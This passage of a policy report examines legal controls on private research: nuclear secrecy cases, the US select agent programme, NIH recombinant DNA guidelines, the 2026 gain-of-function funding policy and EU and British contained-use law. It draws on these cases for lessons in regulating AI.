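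No higher court ruled on his decision. On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, which contained much the same information. The government dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect. Under a settlement in September 1980, it agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the defendants bore legal costs of about $250,000.

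The constitutional question remains open. Warren's ruling was preliminary and concerned the design of a hydrogen bomb, for which the argument for secrecy is unusually strong. A court might view a company's research on cheaper reactor fuel differently. The government may also have preferred to leave the matter unsettled. At a hearing in 1980, Congressman Paul McCloskey asked a Department of Energy lawyer whether the threat of using the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself. The lawyer answered that this "may very well be true", according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

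### What secrecy cost

Secrecy can make researchers repeat work that others have already done. Quist gives an example from the Second World War, when the US Navy was developing a way to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion. The Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the atomic bomb, did not adopt the method until 1944. The physicist Leo Szilard later testified that it did so only because at least two scientists had broken the rules against sharing information. The AEC's 1964 plan for centrifuges would have caused similar waste, because companies would have had to rediscover what the AEC's contractors already knew in order to continue.

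It is harder to tell how many companies secrecy deterred, because a firm that never starts a project leaves little evidence. But industry representatives told the AEC that Part 26 would force them to hand over a large amount of commercially valuable information. In their experience, the agency did not always keep such information from competitors.

Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to check the government's work. Important parts of Livermore's laser-fusion research stayed classified until December 1993, and Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) describes researchers in Japan and Germany getting their first detailed look at the results. During the Progressive case, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator requesting an investigation into the government's own release of classified information. The Department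 of Energy classified their letter and declassified it only the day before a congressional hearing on the case.

### The spread of centrifuges

These controls did not keep centrifuge technology from spreading. According to the National Security Archive, Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a German firm while West Germany was still under occupation, and US authorities blocked the sale. West Germany and the Netherlands later classified their own research at American urging. But in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

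Secrecy had failed in other ways during the Second World War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

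Secrecy may still have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, points out that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group possessing a nuclear weapon. But such a group would need plutonium or highly enriched uranium as well as a design, and governments guard both materials closely. It is therefore hard to tell how much secrecy has helped.

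## How does the law control private laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens?

A private laboratory in the United States must register with the federal government before it can hold a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on an official list. The rule applies even to a company that takes no public money. Like much of nuclear law, it regulates possession of a dangerous material. But pathogens are harder to track than uranium, because a thief can grow a large supply from a trace and many pathogens also live in animals or soil.

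Two agencies jointly run the registration system, called the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers threats to livestock and crops. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered. About 17 per cent were companies, 5 per cent were private non-profit bodies, and the rest were universities and government laboratories. No company had approval to work at the highest biosafety level, which is for diseases such as Ebola.

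### From mail order to registration

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a supplier in Maryland. He made the order look as if it came from a legitimate laboratory, and the supplier's staff became suspicious only when he rang to ask why the delivery was taking so long. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors could charge Harris only with fraud for how he had ordered them, and he received probation.

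Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories to register if they sent or received the most dangerous agents. A laboratory that already had a culture and kept it did not have to register. The government therefore had no complete record of who held anthrax in the autumn of 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the registration requirement to laboratories that possessed dangerous agents without transferring them.

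### What a company must do before it can work with plague

A small company that wants to test a plague vaccine starts by checking the list of regulated agents, which has more than 60 entries. Plague is listed as a "Tier 1" agent, one of those with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, so extra security rules apply. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) gives the criteria for listing agents that threaten animals and plants, including how much harm they do, how they spread and whether a treatment or vaccine exists. Since 2018 officials have also had to consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease.

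The company then applies for registration, naming the agents, the rooms and the people who will have access, and describing the work. It also appoints a responsible official, an employee who must make sure that the company follows the rules, and writes plans for preventing theft, protecting staff from infection and responding to an accident. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which covers only the declared agents and work. The company must get an amendment to add a laboratory room or another pathogen later. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024.

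The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks the company and everyone who will have access to the pathogens. It searches records for anything that legally disqualifies them, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The programme barred 18 people that year, and none of the four who appealed succeeded.

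Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must also assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access, because a records check cannot identify a trusted scientist who turns to crime. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an Army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before he could stand trial.

The company needs the programme's approval for the transfer of its first plague culture. This control would have stopped Harris, because only a registered laboratory can receive a select agent. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024.

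The company can then do most of the experiments it declared without asking again. But it needs separate approval for a few "restricted experiments". These include making a pathogen resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control, and combining the original SARS virus with the one that causes COVID-19. In 2024 the programme received two requests for restricted experiments, both to produce versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them.

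### Inspections and penalties

Inspectors return at least every three years, when the registration comes up for renewal, and usually once in between, often without warning. They examine laboratories and records and interview staff. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024.

The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, but it has not published the number of inspections for that year. It issued 88 per cent of the reports within its target of 30 working days. Nearly all the late ones followed a lapse in government funding that autumn, which limited the programme's work for 43 days. Inspectors found two problems during the year that needed immediate action.

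The programme can suspend all or part of a registration if a breach endangers health or safety, and can revoke it after repeated failures. The laboratory must then stop using the agents immediately. For less urgent problems, the laboratory can agree to a corrective plan and keep working. The programme can also refer a laboratory for civil fines. The 2002 Act capped these at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and the caps were later adjusted for inflation. Anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years.

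Officials rarely suspend or revoke registrations or seek fines. In 2024 they suspended and revoked none, and referred one organisation for possible fines over its inventory and records. They also notified the FBI of 14 security matters. Nine concerned missing biological agents, but one laboratory found its material and the other eight cases resulted from poor record-keeping.

### Whether registration has made laboratories safer

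In *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) looked for evidence that the programme works and for lessons for AI regulators. They found that officials suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, and took this as a sign that some laboratories would behave dangerously without supervision.

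The ten cases show that inspectors found serious breaches and had the power to act on them, but not how many accidents or thefts the programme prevented. A laboratory with bad security might never have attracted a thief, and one that lost its registration might have corrected the fault anyway. A higher number of cases could mean stricter inspectors or worse laboratories.

Between January 2014 and December 2021, CDC officials received 113 requests for experiments that might be restricted and decided that 20 of them were. They refused eight because the results could have made a disease harder to control in people. The study also credits the programme with preventing about ten experiments by late 2021, but the underlying count is these eight refusals.

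These refusals are better evidence than the suspensions, because officials stopped particular experiments before they began. But nobody knows whether the experiments would have hurt anyone, and the refusals may have prevented some useful discoveries. Only nine of the 276 registered organisations were proposing or conducting restricted experiments.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also interviewed three former CDC officials, all of whom thought registration was effective. The officials knew the system well but had also helped to run it. One had since moved to a senior job at a laboratory that the programme inspects, so her support is somewhat stronger evidence.

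The Federal Select Agent Program reports that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents since 2003, and that nobody in the general public has fallen ill from that work. But laboratory outbreaks were also rare before 2003, so this record is only weak evidence of the rules' effect.

Reports of accidents are more common. In 2024 laboratories reported 273 releases, a category that includes needlesticks, spills and bites from infected animals. None caused illness. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. This doesn't prove that registration prevents accidents, because staff at registered laboratories usually know which agent they are handling, while many unregistered laboratories are hospital or diagnostic laboratories that discover a select agent in a patient's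 sample after staff have already handled it without special protection.

A dangerous mistake can also go undetected for years at a registered laboratory. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had shipped as dead. Dugway was registered, yet it had been sending out inadequately sterilised samples for about a decade.

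### The cost to research

The government expected its first rule on possession, issued in December 2002, to affect more than 1,500 institutions. Brickley, in *Sweeping controls on select agents*, reported estimates that the rule would cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. Far fewer institutions are registered now, and the number has mostly fallen since 2015. Two of the three organisations that withdrew in 2024 were companies. All three said they no longer needed the agents, but a laboratory might give the same reason if the rules had made the work too expensive.

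Scientists complain about the burden of the select agent rules. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers reported using research money for required security upgrades. One former official they interviewed had a colleague who faced a year's wait for registration, and another knew a professor who avoided select agents because of the rules. A literature review they consulted found contradictory evidence on whether the programme had held back research overall.

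Registration can take years. One of the seven new registrations approved in 2024 came from an application submitted in 2019. The applicant may cause some of the delay, for instance by being slow to finish a building, so a long wait alone does not show that officials were slow.

### Lists and engineered pathogens

A list of regulated pathogens is easy to apply. A company that holds plague bacteria can quickly check whether it must register, and a court can decide fairly easily whether the company broke the law. Standard checklists also let inspectors work competently without being leading experts on every pathogen.

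The law requires the departments to review their list every two years, but revising it can take much longer, so the list goes out of date. In March 2020 APHIS asked for comments on removing several agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock. Commenters overwhelmingly supported removing the three species, and APHIS's experts judged that modern farming limited their spread. But the species stayed on the list until January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). They were the three agents most often registered with CDC in 2024, so the delay affected many laboratories.

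Keeping a fairly harmless microbe on the list for too long mainly wastes money. The greater danger is that someone will engineer a microbe the list does not cover. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this the programme's main weakness because they think engineered pathogens could cause the worst pandemics.

The rules cover some engineered microbes. The list includes certain hybrids of the two SARS viruses, and the restricted experiments include some changes to listed agents. A weakened strain can be exempt, but according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024), it comes back under the rules if someone restores or increases its ability to cause disease. The rules don't cover microbes that were never listed, so a company could make one of them more contagious without having to register it. The United States has other policies on such work, but they have mainly been conditions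 of federal funding.

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for work with most microbes that cause human disease, including new ones that are not on any list. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, applicants must assess the dangers of their research and plan how to control them, from the design of an experiment to the publication of its results. Canada also applies stricter rules to a list of especially dangerous agents.

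Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer the Canadian system, though they think it is probably far from perfect. It requires somebody to judge how dangerous a microbe will be before it exists, and well-informed experts can disagree about that. The applicant makes the first assessment and has a reason to make its own research sound safe, so the regulator needs enough expertise to notice if it does. US officials have considered proposals to make the select agent rules more sensitive to risk, but have not adopted them. The reasons are unclear, but Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that CDC inspectors may lack the necessary expertise, or that the agency may fear blame if it approves something that later goes wrong.

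Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend regulating AI with checklists for known dangers and case-by-case judgement for uncertain ones. They add that governments may need to slow or pause development when nobody can assess the risk reliably. They also see the programme as evidence that a government can employ inspectors who understand advanced research, although they expect AI experts to be harder to hire than biologists.

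### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small Californian town of Reedley, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026), she found about 1,000 mice, vials with labels such as "HIV" and "Malaria", a refrigerator labelled "Ebola", and workers packing pregnancy tests.

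The company, Prestige Biotech, had moved there from nearby Fresno, where it had operated as Universal Meditech and sold COVID-19 tests. A dissatisfied customer had sued it, and a court-ordered inspection found an unsanitary warehouse. Prosecutors alleged that Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the company, moved it and changed its name to escape scrutiny.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that federal agencies were slow to help the town. It said the FBI declined to investigate and CDC refused to speak to city officials. CDC later determined that at least 20 potentially infectious agents were present, but nobody tested the vials. Han reported in the South China Morning Post that CDC cited its protocol as the reason it did not test unlabelled samples, while the committee complained that the lack of testing made it impossible to assess the danger to residents. CDC told Newsweek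 that it "strongly disputes" the criticism.

The select agent rules did not cover much of what the officials identified. Dengue, hepatitis B and C, herpes simplex and rubella are not on the list, so a company can hold them without registering. Ebola is on the list, but a label on a refrigerator does not prove that the virus was inside. Canada's law would have required a licence for the collection, but the operator could have hidden from that regulator too, so somebody would still have had to find the warehouse.

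In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of fraud over $3.8 million worth of faulty COVID-19 tests and of lying to the Food and Drug Administration about his identity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026). Prosecutors had not charged him with running an illegal laboratory, and his lawyer denied that he had run one. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reported that the judge postponed sentencing in August to allow a motion for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported another delay in October.

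In early 2026, investigators found a second suspected laboratory in a Las Vegas house. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reports that the house belonged to a company registered under one of Zhu's aliases and that the tip came from someone who worked there. As in Reedley, the discovery depended on a person who happened to see inside the building.

The Reedley case led some members of Congress to call for rules on unlicensed laboratories, but in May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that laws to regulate small independent ones were still lacking. Meanwhile, the select agent programme has been working on the problem of laboratories that find listed agents they didn't know they had. APHIS has counted at least 100 such reports since 2003. Many involved samples left behind by departed researchers, and some samples had been put in storage decades before the rules existed.

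In January 2024 APHIS proposed adding to its regulations a requirement that anyone who finds an unregistered select agent report it immediately. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) updated only the list of select agents and toxins and left the other proposed changes for later. In September 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on a new form for reporting these discoveries. A clear duty to report would help a university that finds anthrax in an old freezer, but it would not expose a company that knowingly keeps an agent secret.

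## What happened when genetic-engineering rules were tied to federal money?

Tying the rules to grants gave the US government much more control over universities than over companies. Since 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has set safety rules for recombinant DNA research at institutions that receive NIH funding for such work, and many companies have followed them voluntarily. In 2026 the government also used funding conditions to restrict experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, including those involving engineered microbes that the select agent list does not cover.

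### The moratorium and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied.

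In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the moratorium. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as using a weakened strain of bacteria that was unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The participants judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all for the time being.

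NIH turned these recommendations into its Guidelines in June 1976. It could act quickly because it already paid for much of the research and could add a condition to its grants without waiting for a new law.

### One grant binds the whole institution

NIH (1994) applied the Guidelines to all recombinant DNA research "conducted at or sponsored by" an institution that receives any NIH support for such research. NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) of Interest to IBCs* explains that one funded project is enough. If a university has a single NIH grant for putting a gene into yeast, a laboratory elsewhere on campus that works on recombinant viruses with a drug company's money must follow the Guidelines too.

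The NIH Guidelines count private organizations as institutions, so a company that accepts an NIH grant for one recombinant DNA project must follow the guidelines in all its other recombinant DNA work. A company with no such grant can choose whether to comply, unless another funder or a state or local law requires it to.

How much permission a researcher needs depends on the experiment. The 1994 version had five tiers:

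| What the researcher needed | Example |
|---|---|
| Approval from the NIH director, after advice from a national committee, and from the institution's biosafety committee | Transferring genes into patients in a novel way |
| Approval from NIH staff and the biosafety committee | Cloning genes for toxins that are lethal at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight |
| Approval from the biosafety committee before starting | Growing more than 10 litres of culture |
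| Notice to the biosafety committee on starting | Some work with whole plants |
| Nothing | Experiments that NIH had exempted |

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC), appointed by the institution itself, makes most decisions, so oversight depends heavily on how well the committee reviews research. It has at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community.

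If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for the project and for other recombinant DNA research there. It can also require the institution to seek NIH approval for every recombinant DNA project. These penalties give a university's managers a reason to watch all their laboratories, because one careless researcher can cost colleagues their grants. But NIH cannot use the Guidelines to fine anyone or close a laboratory.

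### Martin Cline's grants

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), received the best-known penalty. Cline wanted to treat beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by removing some of a patient's bone marrow, adding working genes to the cells and putting them back. In July 1980, while a UCLA committee was still considering his proposal, he tried the treatment on one patient in Israel and another in Italy. The committee turned him down a few days later. He had also used recombinant DNA without approval from UCLA's biosafety committee.

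The treatment apparently neither helped nor harmed the patients. The Los Angeles Times reported the story that October, and in 1981 NIH concluded that Cline had broken both its human-subjects rules and the Guidelines. He lost research grants, gave up his post as head of a division at UCLA, and had to accept closer supervision of his later work. For three years, NIH attached its findings to his new grant applications.

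The case shows that losing federal money can badly damage an academic career. It also shows how limited NIH's oversight was, since it acted only after the experiments were over. A company scientist who ran the same experiments with private money would have had no NIH grant to lose.

### Why Congress left companies out

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies reported that no existing law clearly covered all recombinant DNA research. It recommended a new law that would bind companies as well as universities. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers sponsored the leading bills. Kennedy's would have set up a national commission to regulate the research.

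Many scientists who had accepted the Guidelines lobbied against the bills. NIH could relax its own rules as evidence came in, but they worried that a commission or a statute would keep rules based on early fears in place. The evidence was already changing by June 1977, when specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12, the laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that most researchers used. They concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make it capable of causing an epidemic.

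Supporters of legislation also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Kennedy dropped his bill in the autumn of 1977, and Rogers's never became law. By the end of 1978, Congress had largely lost interest.

### The voluntary scheme for companies

In 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to the Guidelines. A company could register a biosafety committee with NIH and submit experiments for approval as a university would, and NIH promised to protect the company's trade secrets. The company could withdraw at any time.

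The 10-litre limit mattered most to industry, because a factory may need thousands of litres while a university laboratory rarely needs more than 10. Eli Lilly asked for and received NIH's approval to grow insulin-producing bacteria on a larger scale, although it did not depend on NIH grants.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, examined these arrangements in its 1981 report *Impacts of Applied Genetics*. It noted that the government had no way to make companies comply. NIH did not inspect their laboratories either, so it knew about their research mostly from the companies themselves.

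### Cambridge makes the Guidelines law

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research locally, though Congress would not do so nationally. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory there for recombinant DNA experiments that needed fairly strict containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci objected, and the city council asked for a halt to such work while it studied the matter.

The city appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. They included a structural engineer and a nun who worked as a nurse. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance to that effect. It applied to anyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city, regardless of who funded the work, and allowed the city to fine violators.

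In 1981 Cambridge revised its ordinance to deal with commercial work, shortly before the biotechnology company Biogen opened a laboratory there. Many other companies followed, and the city became one of the world's largest centres of the industry. The binding rules clearly did not drive companies away, although most probably came because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are there. A company that disliked the ordinance could have moved to a neighbouring town, but several other towns and two states, Maryland and New York, also passed rules.

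### Did the rules work on companies?

Voluntary rules arguably worked. Companies set up committees, asked for approvals they did not legally need, and caused no known outbreak with a recombinant organism.

The other reading is that the companies had their own reasons to be careful. If a company had ignored the Guidelines and a worker had then fallen ill, a court could easily have treated the breach as evidence of negligence. Many of the companies' scientists came from universities where the Guidelines were normal practice, and some of their research still took place there under the funding condition. Drug companies would later need FDA approval for their products. In 1977 and 1978 they also worried that a scandal might revive the bills in Congress.

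That last worry cannot fully explain why companies complied, because they went on complying after the bills had died. But compliance was also getting easier. NIH relaxed the Guidelines repeatedly from 1978 onwards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments or moved them to low containment. The lack of outbreaks is weak evidence that the rules worked, because if K-12 was as harmless as the Falmouth specialists thought, a company could have ignored the Guidelines in most experiments without making anyone ill.

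A better test would be a company that stood to lose a lot of money by waiting for permission. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a Californian company that had modified a bacterium to protect crops from frost, came close to being one. In 1985 it injected the bacterium into trees on the roof of its building before it had permission for outdoor tests. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the company under pesticide law, and could do so whether or not it took federal grants.

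The second reading therefore seems more accurate, but the Guidelines still mattered because they gave careful companies a detailed standard to follow, which courts and city councils could also borrow. Their record does not show that a company would obey a voluntary rule that was expensive to follow.

### The ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily between people. Scientists use it to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. Critics fear that an enhanced microbe could escape and start a pandemic.

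On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an order that directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" research of this kind and called for a new policy within 120 days. The policy was more than ten months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline.

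The United States Government (2026) dated the finished policy 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these results:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life;
- disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
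- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- re-creating an agent that has been eradicated or has died out.

The ban applies only if the research could also have serious consequences for society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. If a project merely has the potential to produce one of the seven results, an agency can fund it after an independent federal panel confirms that it falls outside the ban. Purely computational work, such as designing a new microbe with software, is mostly exempt until someone proposes to make the microbe.

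Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. If a funded project unexpectedly starts to look like banned research, they must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the policy can immediately lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

An institution that lied about its research could owe far more than its grant. Grant agreements must now state that obeying the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. A law firm warns in a summary on Mondaq that this could expose institutions to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment.

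Some scientists think the ban is too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued for investing in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to prevent and treat disease. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. It also reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had its own procedures.

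### Research without federal money

The policy places some duties on private research. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. If it finds dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work funded from other sources, it must report the work each year to its main federal funder. The policy counts companies as institutions, so a vaccine company with one federal research contract would have to report such experiments even if it paid for them itself.

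But the policy requires only reporting for that work. It "strongly" encourages the company to prevent or stop dangerous experiments but does not forbid it to pay for them. In this respect the policy is weaker than the recombinant DNA Guidelines, which apply in full to privately funded work at a federally funded institution. A company with no federal money does not have to report, though officials may hold lax oversight against it if it later seeks a grant or contract.

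The 2025 order was meant to close this gap left by previous policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). It gave officials 180 days to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research that receives no federal funding, and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority. That deadline passed on 1 November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*.

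A footnote in the July 2026 policy acknowledged that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute, and left the options for private research to a working group of federal agencies. The order had told the government to carry out measures on private research, but more than eight months after the deadline it was still planning to explore them.

Congress has not filled the gap either. The *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025*, a House bill named after the order, went to two committees in June 2025. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate proposal from the same Congress, would create a board to review high-risk research, but only research proposed for federal funding.

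### NIH rewrites its Guidelines

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the recombinant DNA Guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover laboratory research that might endanger human health, whether it involves genetically modified organisms or natural pathogens and toxins. Work on genetically modified plants would no longer be covered, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

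The draft would also extend the rules to any institution that receives NIH money. At present they apply only to institutions that receive it for recombinant DNA research. Under the new policy, a company with a small NIH grant to develop a blood test would have to apply the rules to its privately funded work on viruses.

That company would need NIH to approve its written promise to comply, and would have to renew the promise at least every four years. It would also have to publish its biosafety committee's minutes and its accident reports on its website, with some redactions. In return, a single committee member could approve certain low-risk experiments. A university that depends on NIH will accept these terms, but a company might decide that a small grant is not worth the publicity and turn it down, in which case the policy would not apply to it at all.

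NIH accepted comments on the draft until 19 October 2026 and planned to give institutions six months to prepare after publishing the final version. The draft only encourages institutions without NIH funding to follow its principles, and NIH asked commenters how to persuade them to do so.

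## How does EU law reach genetic research whoever pays for it?

EU law regulates genetic research according to what a laboratory does, so unlike the NIH Guidelines, it applies whoever pays for the work. A company in the EU that genetically modifies a microbe in its own laboratory comes under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009).

The directive applies to "contained use", which means modifying microorganisms, or growing, storing, transporting or destroying modified ones, while using containment measures to limit their contact with people and the environment. Its duties apply to the "user", meaning any person or organisation responsible for the work. Microorganisms include viruses and cultured animal and plant cells, so the directive covers a large part of the biotechnology industry.

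### The 1990 directive and its successor

The first contained-use directive dates from April 1990. It sorted microbes into two groups and treated small-scale research differently from industrial production. A 1998 amendment replaced that scheme with four risk classes. According to the European Parliament's *Contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms*, the 2009 directive combined the original and its amendments in one text, and its only new elements concerned committee procedures.

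Whether the directive applies depends on the technique as well as the activity. It exempts mutagenesis, for example, in which researchers cause mutations with chemicals or radiation. The directive probably would not apply to a company that made a virus more contagious by passing it repeatedly between animals, because the virus would not legally count as genetically modified. Separate EU rules on worker safety would still apply if the virus could infect people.

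### Risk classes

Before the work starts, the user must assess its risks. The user first identifies any harmful properties of the original microbe, the inserted gene and the vector that carries the gene into the cell, then considers how severe and how likely any harm would be, and whether the work adds to the risk, for instance by creating aerosols. The result determines which of four classes the work falls into, each with a matching level of containment.

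| Class | Risk | Some of the laboratory measures required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Easily cleaned benches, suitable protective clothing |
| 2 | Low | Restricted access, biohazard signs, killing the microbes in waste |
| 3 | Moderate | Isolated laboratory suite, gloves, and usually filtered exhaust air |
| 4 | High | Airlock, shower, full change of clothing, treatment of water from sinks and showers |

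If it is unclear which class applies, the user must apply the stricter measures unless the national authority accepts evidence that weaker ones are enough.

### A start-up's first three projects

The class also determines how long a company must wait:

| Class | First project of this class at the premises | Later projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No wait after notifying the authority of the premises | No notification |
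| 2 | 45 days after notification, unless the authority objects or agrees to an earlier start | No wait after notification |
| 3 or 4 | Written consent, with a decision due within 90 days | Written consent, with a decision due within 45 days |

Suppose a start-up moves into a new laboratory and notifies the authority on 1 February. That day it can begin class 1 work, such as putting an enzyme gene into baker's yeast. On 1 March it notifies its first class 2 project, a vaccine made from a weakened strain of *Salmonella*. If it hears nothing, it can start the project on 15 April.

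On 1 June the company asks to modify the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, work that would probably be class 3. The authority has until 30 August to decide. This time the company cannot start without permission, even if the authority misses its deadline. Any time the authority spends waiting for information it has requested or consulting the public is added to the deadline. If the company takes 20 days to answer a question, the deadline moves to 19 September.

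The company can ask the authority to keep commercially sensitive details secret, but not its name and address, the location and class of the work, the general characteristics of the microbe, the containment measures or the foreseeable harm.

### Enforcement in Britain

The directive requires national authorities to organise inspections but does not say how often, and it sets no penalties, so enforcement depends on national law. Britain implemented the directive through the *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* and kept them after leaving the EU.

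The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, administers the regulations jointly with ministers. The British waiting periods start when HSE acknowledges a notification, which it must do within 10 working days, so the start-up could wait up to two weeks longer than under the directive. Consent for class 3 work also takes at least 30 days, because members of the public have that long to comment. HSE's *Do I need to pay a fee?* lists charges of £538 for notifying premises for class 1 work, £1,074 for a class 2 project and £1,163 for a class 3 project, so the start-up would pay a total of £2,775.

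HSE and ministers can order a company in writing to suspend or end a project at any time, and they can revoke a consent. The company can appeal, but it must obey the order in the meantime. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, HSE's inspectors can also enter a laboratory, take samples, question staff and serve notices that require improvements or prohibit dangerous work. Breaking the regulations is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison.

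*A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan, 2007) reports that HSE handled 1,117 notifications of work with genetically modified organisms between April 2002 and late 2007, or about 200 a year. The unit responsible also regulated work with dangerous human pathogens. It had 26 staff, including 15 specialist inspectors, and cost about £1.5 million a year.

These figures show that a fairly small team can supervise a large field of research, but they do not measure how many accidents the team prevented. Inspectors also depend on laboratories to notify them, so they could easily miss a secret laboratory like the one in the Reedley warehouse.

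### Germany's genetic engineering act

In 1989 a court in Hesse blocked a plant where the chemical company Hoechst planned to make insulin with modified bacteria. It held that companies could not use genetic engineering in this way until parliament passed a law allowing it. Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act the following year. The act restricted companies but gave them the legal basis to use the technology. Hoechst did not start commercial production until 1998.

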